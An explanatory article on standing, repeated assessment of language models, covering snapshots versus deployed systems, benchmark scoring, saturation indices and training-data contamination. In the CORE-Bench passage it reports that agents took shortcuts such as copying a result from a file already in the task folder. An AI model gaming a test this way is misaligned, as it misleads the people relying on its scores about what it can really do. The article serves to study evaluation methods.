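# Repeated multidisciplinary assessment of language models

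## What is a standing assessment of a language model?

A standing assessment is a programme that tests language models repeatedly, by a stated method, with no planned end. A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. This training also enables it to do many other things, such as answer questions, translate and write software. Researchers cannot easily predict which tasks a given model can do, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, so they have to test it.

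Most of that testing happens once. According to *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026), a company usually runs a set of tests when it releases a model, publishes the scores in a document called a model card, and does not update them. The company chooses which scores to publish. A standing assessment tests new models as they appear and retests the ones people already use.

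### Snapshots and deployed systems

Training a language model produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, that govern how the model responds to any input. A snapshot is a dated version of the model with fixed weights. Someone who opens a chat assistant uses a deployed system, which combines a snapshot with the company's standing instructions to it, any search or other tools, filters that block certain requests, and the software that serves the model to all users at once. The company can change any of the other parts without changing the weights.

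Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a page for developers who use its Claude models, makes nearly the same distinction. Anthropic promises that a model ID refers to one fixed snapshot for as long as the ID exists. The promise does not cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the logic that picks each word from the model's predicted probabilities. Updates to these components occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour, and Anthropic tells developers to suspect them first when a stable model starts behaving oddly.

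Product names add to the problem because some are only pointers. On Anthropic's service, the short name claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while the similar-looking claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* for July 2026, requests for gpt-5.6 go to a model called gpt-5.6-sol. A tester who records only the product name may be unable to tell a year later which model they tested. A user raised this problem on OpenAI's developer forum in a *Feature Request* for a dated snapshot of GPT-5. The user wrote that the company could keep its instructions hidden, and that researchers needed only a version "whose behavior won't change out from under published results."

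Snapshots also become unavailable. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the dates on which the company withdraws old models. In June 2026, the company announced that it would shut down a group of image models on December 1. After a shutdown, nobody outside the company can query the old version.

Whether to test the snapshot or the whole system depends on who needs the result. A researcher comparing models will usually prefer a snapshot, because fewer things can change. A law firm in Buenos Aires should test the whole system its lawyers use. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a summarising model trained mainly on US case law misses the procedural structure of an Argentine civil filing, and a test of the isolated model might never reveal the failure.

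### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. GPQA-Diamond, a widely used one, consists of 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each. The evaluator places each question in a prompt, a text that tells the model what to do and how to set out its answer, and sends it off with settings such as the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. A short program finds the chosen letter in the reply and compares it with the answer key. Since the same model can answer the same question differently on another try, evaluators usually go through the whole set several times. With $n$ questions and $k$ tries at each, and $x_{ij}$ equal to 1 when try $j$ at question $i$ is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score is the plain average:

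$$S = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} x_{ij}$$

When a question has no single right answer, a person or another language model (a model judge) scores the response against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. For programming tasks, the evaluator runs the model's code and checks whether it passes a set of tests.

All this leaves much to the evaluator's discretion. In December 2025, *why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, compared four software packages for running GPQA-Diamond and found four different prompts, with default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. Across various prompts and temperatures, one openly available model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%. That spread is not statistically significant on 198 questions, and repeated runs with the same settings varied about as much. The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and lets it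 work through a task in many steps, had a larger effect. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems, changing only the scaffold moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%.

Two careful parties can therefore publish quite different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. The release materials for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 listed 65% on GPQA-Diamond, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs, with a margin of 3 points. Epoch AI's staff attributed the gap to differences in settings but could not identify which settings were responsible, because benchmark administrators often do not report the prompt and temperature they used.

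Even when the settings match, a score is still uncertain because a benchmark's questions are a sample of those that could have been asked. A different 198 questions would have produced a different score. Statisticians at NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, therefore distinguish accuracy on the questions asked from "generalized accuracy", which is accuracy across the wider pool of questions that the sample represents. Generalized accuracy is the relevant figure for judging, for example, whether a model is good at chemistry. They estimate it with a statistical model that also estimates how hard each question is, and they tried the method on 22 leading models and three benchmarks.

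A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their scores. Some are run by a benchmark's makers, and others gather results from many benchmarks. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, has no fixed questions and ranks models by the votes of users, who compare two answers without knowing which model wrote which. Leaderboards usually grow by adding rows, which doesn't make them standing assessments. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues complain that nobody retests the models on one well-known site after their initial release. The table then ranks a result from March above one from November as though both described the present.

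### Four features of a standing assessment

The programme has to recur in rounds. A round is one complete cycle of testing, marking and reporting, and the gap between rounds can be a day or a year. GardenBench, for example, runs just over a hundred small tests every day on models from seven companies, for less than $50 a run.

Someone also has to renew the tasks, or at least check that they still work. Questions become less useful as copies of them get into training data (contamination) and as the best models approach full marks (saturation). *On the missing benchmarks layer* instead proposes a benchmark "built once, and measured forever", which an organisation reruns for each new model and after each change to its own systems. This saves work and keeps the scores comparable. But the proposal leaves open how to keep the questions out of training data, a problem that anyone running an assessment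 indefinitely will soon have to solve.

People from several disciplines should design the tasks and mark the answers, because few people have both the legal knowledge to judge an answer about tenancy and the statistical knowledge to decide how many such answers to collect. Automated marking works against this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written by a group of government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, warns that choosing to mark by machine draws evaluators towards abilities a machine can easily mark and away from the ability they set out to measure. The network advises them to check automated marks against human judgement on a representative sample. GardenBench avoids this problem by asking only questions that a program can mark by matching text exactly. This is part of why it can run daily,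 but it also makes it of little use for assessing whether a contract is well drafted.

Finally, the results have to be comparable from one year to the next. The network therefore advises evaluators to use the same criteria, rubrics and markers throughout. It is more flexible about prompts, since a prompt that suits one model may hinder another, and an evaluator who wants to measure the best a model can do may reasonably adapt it. Evaluators should also keep the full logs, record the model version, the provider and every setting, and number each version of the test. According to *GRAFITE* (2026), which presents a platform for continuous testing, the common evaluation toolkits focus on one-time measurement and leave users to keep track of changes.

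Renewal and continuity conflict. *GRAFITE* also warns that a constantly updated question set is badly suited to measuring absolute change, because the test changes along with the model. Even a programme with all four features must decide in every round how much continuity to give up for renewal, or the reverse.

### Three kinds of repetition

"Testing again" can mean three things. Suppose a law faculty writes 200 questions, each with one correct answer, and gives them to a popular chat assistant in January. The assistant gets 150 right, or 75%.

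**The same system on the same tasks.** In July the faculty asks the same assistant the same questions, and it gets 138 right, or 69%. This kind of repetition can detect drift, a change over time in how a deployed system behaves under the same name. To judge whether the assistant has drifted, the faculty needs the results for each question from both rounds, because the two percentages don't show how many answers changed in each direction. If the system had not changed, a flip from right to wrong would be as likely as one from wrong to right. A split at least as uneven as 20 answers getting worse and 8 getting better would then occur less than 4% of the time. A split of 40 and 28 lowers the score by the same 12 questions, but chance alone would produce one at least that uneven about 18% of the time.

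Even when a drop is real, assessors can't tell its cause from the score alone. The company may have swapped the model snapshot, rewritten the assistant's instructions or tightened a filter. Or the law may have changed in April, and the assistant, which can search the web, now loses a mark for giving the new, correct answer. Someone therefore has to recheck the answer key, even though the questions are meant to stay the same.

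The following January, a new model takes the same test and scores 184 out of 200, or 92%, compared with 75% the year before. This shows progress on these 200 questions, but it is harder to tell how much progress it shows in law, because the questions have been on the faculty's website for a year and the new model may have trained on them. Only 16 questions also remain to be gained, so the next two models' scores can differ little from this one or from each other.

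**Any model on new tasks.** The faculty writes 200 new questions and keeps them private. The new model scores 81%. New questions guard against leaked and worn-out ones, but the faculty can't tell from this score alone whether the model had seen the old questions or the new ones are harder. To find out, the faculty needs a model that cannot have seen either set. The snapshot behind last January's assistant would work if its training ended before the first questions went online and the company still offers it.

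| | Original 200 questions | Fresh 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's snapshot | 75% | 74% |
| New model | 92% | 81% |

Last year's snapshot scores about the same on both sets, so the new model's 11-point drop on the fresh set suggests a leak. If the old snapshot had also dropped to 64%, harder questions would have explained the new model's drop. The year-to-year gain is 7 points on the fresh set, compared with 17 on the old one.

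The faculty should interpret these differences cautiously, though. In a rough calculation that treats the four scores as independent, the 10-point difference between the two drops has a standard error of about 5.5 points, which justifies suspicion but little more. The 7-point gain is no more certain. Two hundred questions is a small sample for measuring differences of this size. Comparing the models question by question would make both estimates somewhat more precise, and adding questions would help further.

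### Early calls for continual evaluation

The idea is older than the current chat assistants. In *Robustness Gym* (January 2021), Goel, Rajani and colleagues described evaluation as "a continual process" and contrasted this with the usual practice of producing "a static artifact", a score on a test set. Their example was a program that picks out names in news articles. The program becomes outdated as new people and organisations enter the news, but a test set drawn from the same old articles as its training data won't show this.

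Robustness Gym was a software toolkit built around a three-step loop. First, the developer decides what to test next, based on the task, the budget and earlier results. Then they build "slices", groups of examples that each probe one weakness. A slice for a program that judges film reviews might contain only very short reviews, reviews with words swapped for synonyms, or reviews with a nonsense string such as "aaaabbbb" added at the end. Finally, they save the slices as a numbered version that others can reuse, and the loop begins again. Goel and colleagues tried the toolkit in a three-hour session with a Salesforce team that maintained a commercial system for detecting sentiment in text. Of 172 slices, 12 showed a drop in performance, the largest being 18%. This is decent evidence that a single average hides weak spots, but it isn't evidence about repetition, because a team hardly has time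 to go through the loop twice in three hours.

Goel and colleagues also found that only 6% of the 3,301 models on the sharing site Hugging Face in September 2020 came with any evaluation information. An earlier project, Dynabench, let a community keep adding harder examples to a shared benchmark. Goel and colleagues focused instead on the individual developer, who has to decide whether to keep a model in use as people discover its faults.

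Neither project asked much about who, apart from developers, should do the judging. That question is central to *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"*, a white paper from the University of Michigan's AI Lab (Jabbour, Chang and colleagues, 2025). It advises organisations to "regularly re-evaluate deployed systems on new benchmarks" and argues that evaluation is not a problem for machine learning specialists alone. One of its two worked cases is a hospital tool that turns the transcript of an appointment into a summary for the patient. Engineers can build the automatic checks, but clinicians and administrators know what the tool has to achieve on a ward, and legal experts know the privacy rules. The hospital would track measures such as the time clinicians save, set thresholds in advance for a worrying change, and have experts read the output at intervals. Both cases are illustrations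 without results, and the paper does not specify how often to repeat a test or how many answers to mark. It does combine recurrence, fresh benchmarks and a mixed group of judges, which are most of the ingredients of a standing assessment.

By 2026 the recommendation had become fairly common. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) calls for a continuous process that tracks behaviour over time and across different conditions of use. The review in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collects 730 recommendations from 52 studies and lists "Lifecycle" as one of five groups of recommended practices. There is less agreement on how to carry out the advice. When NIST published a draft guide to automated testing in January 2026, it acknowledged in its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only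 beginning to emerge."

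## Why do fixed tests stop telling models apart?

After a single year, the law faculty's original test had only 16 questions left with which to separate the new model from its successors. A fixed test eventually runs out of room. Take a model that scores $s$ on a test of $n$ questions, and suppose a better model then gets everything right. Measured in standard errors, the better model's lead is

$$\frac{1-s}{\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}}=\sqrt{\frac{n(1-s)}{s}}$$

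Statisticians usually want a lead of at least 1.96 standard errors before they treat it as real. A model with a perfect score has such a lead only if the other model scores below about 98.1% on a 200-question test, or below about 99.2% on a 500-question test. In both cases, the other model has to miss about four questions. Once several models miss fewer than that, no later model can stand out from them. Most tests stop being useful sooner, because a new model typically gains a few points rather than reaching a perfect score.

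### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest the benchmark allows in practice. Some earlier writers called a benchmark saturated once models reached human-level performance. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues avoid this definition because human scores are often missing or inconsistently measured, and because two models can both beat people and still differ clearly from each other.

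If the top models have similar scores well below the ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated. For example, the five best models on LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, were within 1.1 points of each other at around 79%. Such similar scores can mean that current models share a weakness, that the test is too noisy, or that the test is faulty, as OpenAI concluded about SWE-bench Verified. Stagnation can also end suddenly. In slides on the same study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as a case where a new kind of model could end it.

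The distinction matters to anyone running an ongoing assessment, since a stagnated test may be worth keeping for the next generation of models. But it is hard to apply because few benchmarks come with a reliable estimate of their noise or of their true ceiling, which can be below 100% if the answer key contains mistakes.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues turn the definition into a number between 0 and 1. They start with the standard error of a single score $s$:

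$$SE(s)=\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n_{\text{eff}}}},\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=n^{\alpha}$$

Here $n_{\text{eff}}$ is an "effective" number of questions, and $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1 with a default of 0.5. They then take the gap between the first and fifth models and divide it by the standard error of that gap:

$$R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\sqrt{SE(s_1)^2+SE(s_5)^2}}$$

The index is $\exp(-R^2)$. It approaches 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and 0 when the gap is large. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, 0.9 or more as very high, and below 0.3 as low or very low.

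Suppose the best model scores 92% on a benchmark of 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 90%. With the default setting, the effective number of questions is the square root of 10,000, or 100. The standard error of the gap is then about 4 points, so $R$ is 0.49 and the index is 0.78, which counts as "high" saturation. With $\alpha=1$, all 10,000 questions count. The standard error shrinks to 0.4 points, $R$ rises to 4.9 and the index falls practically to zero, so the same scores now count as "very low" saturation.

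Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives the textbook formula for independent questions. Akhtar and colleagues chose 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the few huge ones would otherwise dominate the results. This is a reasonable way to put very different benchmarks on one scale, but it doesn't measure how noisy any of them is. Epoch AI found that scores also vary with the prompt and software, but nobody has shown that this extra noise makes 10,000 questions only as informative as 100. The ordinary standard error is the right measure for checking whether 92% beats 90% on this test, and by that measure it does.

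Akhtar and colleagues tested how sensitive their index is to its settings. Changing $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1 left the order of the benchmarks much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of them (11 of 60) stayed in the same category. With $\alpha=0$, 23.3% did, and when the first model was compared with the third instead of the fifth, 48.3% did. Most benchmarks that changed category moved to a neighbouring one. The index is therefore fairly good for ranking benchmarks by saturation but poor for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

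The category names can also mislead. The study treats top models as statistically alike when $R$ is 1.96 or less, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02 or more. Nearly the whole "low" category (0.01 to 0.3) therefore covers benchmarks whose top models are statistically alike. MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, has an index of 0.92 because its five best models all scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. Recalculated with $\alpha=1$, the index drops to about 0.14, or "low", even though the gap is still only 1.4 standard errors, too small to separate those models.

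### What sixty benchmarks show

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 model cards and technical reports that large developers had published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks with public documentation, a clear scoring procedure, regular use and a reasonably current leaderboard, then added others to fill gaps such as multilingual tests. Twenty-three researchers recorded the properties of the final 60, and a second person reviewed each entry.

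Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, puts 14 of these in the top category. Raising $\alpha$ can only lower the index, so the textbook formula, which uses a higher $\alpha$, would give a count of 29 or fewer. The proportion of nearly half therefore depends on the default setting as well as on the benchmarks.

Akhtar and colleagues put all the properties into one statistical model and found that a benchmark's age and its number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Older benchmarks were more saturated and larger ones less so. The link with size is partly built into the index, because more questions mean a smaller standard error, which lowers the index even if every model's score stays the same. Larger tests can detect smaller differences between models, so the advice to build them is sound,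 but the study can't show that models take longer to master them.

The evidence that older benchmarks are more often saturated is also weak when age is considered alone. Among benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old, but the difference was not significant. Even if the two groups had split all 60 benchmarks evenly, the 12-point difference would have had a standard error of about 13 points. Age becomes a steady predictor only in the joint model, which accounts for the other properties.

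Akhtar and colleagues suspect that a benchmark's age matters because developers keep optimising for it, though they acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, describe how this can happen without any leaked questions. A team runs its system on a benchmark, studies the failures, and adjusts the prompts, time limits and error handling until the score improves. Some of those changes help only on that benchmark. Akhtar and colleagues' study also can't exclude the simpler explanation that people who wrote tests in 2018 were trying to challenge much weaker models.

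Several features meant to protect benchmarks from saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks seemed more durable than English-only ones, but they were also younger, averaging 33 months compared with 49. Expert-written benchmarks did seem to last longer, although age complicates that comparison too.

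Surprisingly, private test sets were no less saturated than public ones. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone doesn't protect a benchmark once developers know what kind of questions it contains. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of those four had been saturated, a simple count could not have passed the usual 5% threshold, because four benchmarks picked at random from the 60 would all be unsaturated about 6.5% of the time if privacy made no difference. The study compared index values, which is a more sensitive method, but with only four private benchmarks it could still have missed even a large benefit from privacy.

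Some testers nonetheless rely on secrecy. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models on a weighted set of benchmarks, announced in October that 60% of its index now rests on private questions or withheld answers. It can have good reasons for this even if Akhtar and colleagues are right. Keeping questions secret makes scores harder to inflate, but it doesn't prevent saturation when models really improve.

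Saturation also leads to missing scores, because companies stop publishing results that no longer make them look good or are of little use to customers. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the materials for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 give no score for MATH-500 or for MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. A company may also leave out a score to save money or avoid an unfavourable comparison, so a missing score isn't proof of saturation. In any case, readers can't use the test to compare new models with older ones unless somebody else runs it.

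### How quickly scores have risen

Three benchmarks that their makers designed to be hard show how short a useful life can be.

| Benchmark | Early best score | Best score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (January 2025) | 74.2%, with tools |
| ARC-AGI-3 | under 1% (March 2026) | 79% with the standard setup, 100% with OpenAI's |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% |

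Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, many at graduate level, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected from specialists around the world. The two organizations kept questions that the leading models of the time had failed, so early scores were low by design. Phan and colleagues' *Humanity's Last Exam* gave a best score of 8% on the full set in early 2025. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, but the model could use tools, which may account for some of the gain.

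Akhtar and colleagues rated this exam among the less saturated benchmarks, with 11.4 points between the first and fifth models and an index of 0.22. Within months Artificial Analysis had stopped using it regularly, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page now lists it as a "legacy" evaluation, replaced by HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. The exam was running out of room for higher scores, and its answer key was also in doubt. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, which makes it unclear what score a perfect model should get.

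Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The test places a model in small interactive environments without stating the rules or the goal, so the model has to work out both by experimenting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored below 1%. By early September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (or scaffold), which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reported that the model scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter", a setup suited to OpenAI's models.

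The newer GPT-6.2 Astra repeated the pattern in November. It scored 100%, but Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that it needed the special adapter setup. In his November reviews of the new models, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives standard-harness scores of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. After eight months, the adapter leaves almost nothing to measure, while the standard harness still separates the leading models by several points. Whether ARC-AGI-3 can still tell models apart therefore depends on the setup, and someone who saw only the 100% might retire it too early. The adapter result is still legitimate, and it may be more relevant to people who build products, because they can choose their own scaffold.

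The Remote Labor Index is still far from saturated. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which introduced the test, reported a score of 2.5% for the best agent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the test still separates leading models. But the top score has risen by 39 points in 13 months, and there is little reason to expect the test to remain useful for another two years.

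These benchmarks were unusually prominent, and others may stay useful for longer. But these results suggest that annual rounds could be too infrequent for a standing assessment of leading models, because a test that every model fails in one round may leave little room for higher scores by the next.

### When saturation means mastery

If a test's questions are sound and cover the ability in question, its scores can bunch near the top simply because models have learned to do the task. Akhtar and colleagues make this point and call saturation neutral. A saturated test has therefore not necessarily failed, and it can still be worth keeping.

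The level at which scores bunch offers a clue. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the same index to benchmarks grouped by type of task. The saturated mathematics tests all had nearly perfect top scores. Most of the writing tests had also stopped separating models, but at scores well below the maximum. Majumdar's explanation is that a task has a ceiling set by how much the prompt reveals about the desired answer:

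$$R^*=\frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the right output $Y$ before anyone sees the prompt $X$, and $I(X;Y)$ is how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. The ratio $I(X;Y)/H(Y)$ is 1 for a fully specified arithmetic problem. It is lower for a poem, partly because readers want different things. The ratio rises if the user supplies more information, but differences of taste remain. The scores fit this explanation, but they would also fit if writing were just harder to mark consistently.

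Nadgir and colleagues ran a more direct check on a benchmark called CORE-Bench Hard. An agent (a model that can act through software tools) receives the code and data behind a scientific paper. It has to install what it needs, run the analysis and answer questions about the results. In October 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) listed scores of 35.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.7% for GPT-5, both using the CORE-Agent scaffold. Within months, agents were scoring close to full marks.

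The team read the agents' logs to see whether they had earned those marks. They found that 15 of the 45 tasks had errors, such as wrong answers in the key, and 20 allowed shortcuts, such as copying a result from a file already in the folder. Weaker agents had seldom got far enough to expose these faults. The team then corrected or removed the bad tasks and added ten new ones. On the final 39 tasks, the best agent still scored 100% and several others missed only one.

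The top agents again scored too close together to separate on the next 19 tasks, which came from a different mix of fields, including physics and engineering. Both results support the explanation that the top agents have mastered the tasks. But the samples are small, so an agent that solves all 19 tasks could still have a true success rate as low as 83%.

A high average also doesn't mean that a model is dependable. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models scored between 96% and 98%. When a model had to succeed consistently across a group, the average fell to 85.8%. Much of that drop is expected, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets four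 independent questions in a row right only 89% of the time. The researchers also looked for questions on which a failure would be surprising, so the set isn't a fair sample of everyday requests. But the stricter scoring separated the same five models more clearly on the same questions, with scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

The same doubt applies to ARC-AGI-3. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the result impressive but said the key unknown was how robust the ability is. Unlike a perfect score in these environments, tests in unfamiliar ones could settle that.

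A benchmark can stay useful for other purposes after its accuracy scores have converged. *EvalSafetyGap* suggests using such a benchmark as a coarse filter to reject models that fail what their competitors pass. CORE-Bench still showed large differences between scaffolds, with GPT-5.4 scoring 95% with one and 51% with another. When Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents repeatedly, the agents succeeded 93% of the time but gave their own answers an average confidence of only 32%. Their confidence identified wrong answers no better than chance, so a scientist would still have to check every answer.

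## How do test questions leak into training, and what does that do to scores?

A model's score can also rise because the model has already met the questions. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions on a test and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of them. It gets that fifth right, plus 60% of the rest:

$$0.2+0.8\times0.6=0.68$$

The gain is 8 points rather than 20 because the model would have solved 60% of the memorised questions anyway. In general, a model that can solve a share $p$ of the questions and has memorised a random share $m$ gains $m(1-p)$. The same leak adds 2 points for a model that can solve 90%, so leaks raise the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones.

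The formula assumes that the memorised questions are a random sample of the test. If the model had memorised only questions it could already solve, it would still score 60%, and if it had memorised only questions it couldn't solve, it would score 80%. Outsiders can't use this formula to correct a published score because they don't know $m$.

### How questions and answers reach a model

Test questions can leak into training because developers collect much of their training text from the web, where many benchmarks are stored in public files. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), copies of a new benchmark quickly spread to other repositories, forums and derived datasets, so leaving out the original file isn't enough. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found that one late-stage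 training set for Olmo 3 contained, word for word, at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark on which the Olmo team reported scores. The team has since fixed the error, which outsiders could find only because the model's training data was public.

**Paraphrases and translations.** Spiesberger and colleagues also looked for reworded test problems in Olmo 3's training data. They converted about 260 gigabytes of the data into lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, then had a language model judge the closest matches. They found a reworded duplicate for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Some of these may not be copies, since one MBPP exercise, for example, asks for a program that flattens a nested list, which any large collection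 of code is likely to contain. Translation also hides leaks, because an Arabic version of an English question shares almost none of its text.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) notes that blog posts, teaching materials and write-ups can contain a problem's structure and answer even if they never reproduce the test file. Benchmarks built from real software projects are especially vulnerable to this kind of leak, because the project has usually published the correct fix before anyone turns the bug into a test question.

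To test a closed model, evaluators have to send their questions to the developer's servers. The developer's terms determine whether it may train on them, but outsiders can't check what it does. A question without its answer is less harmful, but someone can work out the answer later. An assessment that sends the same private questions to the same developers every year takes this risk each time.

During a test, a model with web search can look up answers it never saw in training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, using an agent called Tongyi Deep Research. For nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a test drawn from medical exams, the agent opened a page containing both the question and its answer.

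Wang and colleagues estimate that such leaks raise scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and on the 77 where its searches returned no suspicious addresses (20.8%). But those 77 may have been harder. The researchers detected an explicit answer leak for only 3 of the 149, which could add 2 points at most.

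A model that finds a leaked answer may also be able to solve the question without it. Anthropic identified 11 leaked answers in Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of web research. When Anthropic blocked the pages and reran the questions, the model still got 8 right, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the same check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still got 5 of 11 right, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

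### What happens when researchers leak questions on purpose

Studies of finished models rarely show how much a leak changed the score, because the leaked questions may also have been easier. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoids this problem by using 2,048 newly created programming questions that nobody could solve by reasoning. Each question showed a code and four options, and only a private list linked the code to the right option. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on half of the answers, and compared their results on the same question.

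| Model | Questions | Without the answer | After training on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SQL (database queries) | 24.8% | 28.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.7% | 31.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | SQL (database queries) | 25.0% | 35.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 25.0% | 29.2% |

The gains range from 3.2 to 10.7 points, and all are statistically significant. They are small given that the training data repeated each answer record 32 times. By the formula above, a model that reliably remembered between 4% and 14% of the answers would gain this much, so training on an answer doesn't mean the model memorises it. The gains also depend on settings such as the temperature and the strength of the extra training, which Singh did not hold constant across the four cases, so they aren't an estimate of how much public benchmarks overstate ability.

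The gains were almost as large on the reworded questions, which still relied on the same link between code and answer.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result when they reworded test questions. They trained small models from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. Up to 10 copies made little difference to scores, but about 100 produced a sharp jump. When they reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to practically zero. But models trained without any copies also scored practically zero, so the exposed models had no mathematical skill to apply to the altered problems. A large model that has seen a solution might well learn the method from it.

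### Practice that only resembles the test

A developer may also train a model on thousands of new logic puzzles because a popular benchmark consists of logic puzzles. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt called this "training on the test task" in 2024. No test question has leaked, and the model may really have become better at puzzles, as a student might by working through past exam papers.

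How much practice helps depends on how closely the training text resembles the test questions. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a benchmark of story-based reasoning problems. Its accuracy rose from 66% to 88% on that half, and to 87% on the other half, which it had not seen. Training on reworded versions of the problems worked about as well. Training on texts that covered similar topics but posed different problems barely changed the score. The formula at the start of this section leaves out the gain on unseen questions, because it counts a memorised answer as helping with only one question.

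The researchers then added four reworded copies of each leaked problem per 10,000 training examples, a rate based on what they had found in real training data. In three models, accuracy on the unseen half ended up 10 to 11 points higher than without the copies. However, the copies together made up 5% of the training examples, and the models went through them ten times. For Olmo 3, part of the difference came from the comparison model getting worse.

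Spiesberger and colleagues suggest reporting a related benchmark alongside the main one to see whether the model has learned a broader skill. Training on reworded MBPP exercises raised Olmo 3's score on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55% to 67%, so it evidently learned something about programming. After the MuSR training, the model's score on a benchmark of detective stories did not improve, but this is a weak check because the model scored close to chance on that benchmark.

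### How testers look for leaks

The oldest way to detect leaked questions is to search the training data for text that overlaps with the test. The developers of GPT-3 looked for shared runs of 13 words, and those of GPT-4 for shared strings of 50 characters. Spiesberger and colleagues tried these filters and several newer ones on the reworded duplicates they had found. No single filter removed more than 6.5%, and all of them together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. Outsiders can't run such a search on the training data of closed models.

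Researchers can look for traces of leaked test questions in a model's answers. In one test, Deng and colleagues hid a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asked the model to fill it in. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), some commercial models did so correctly, which is hard to explain unless they had already seen the question.

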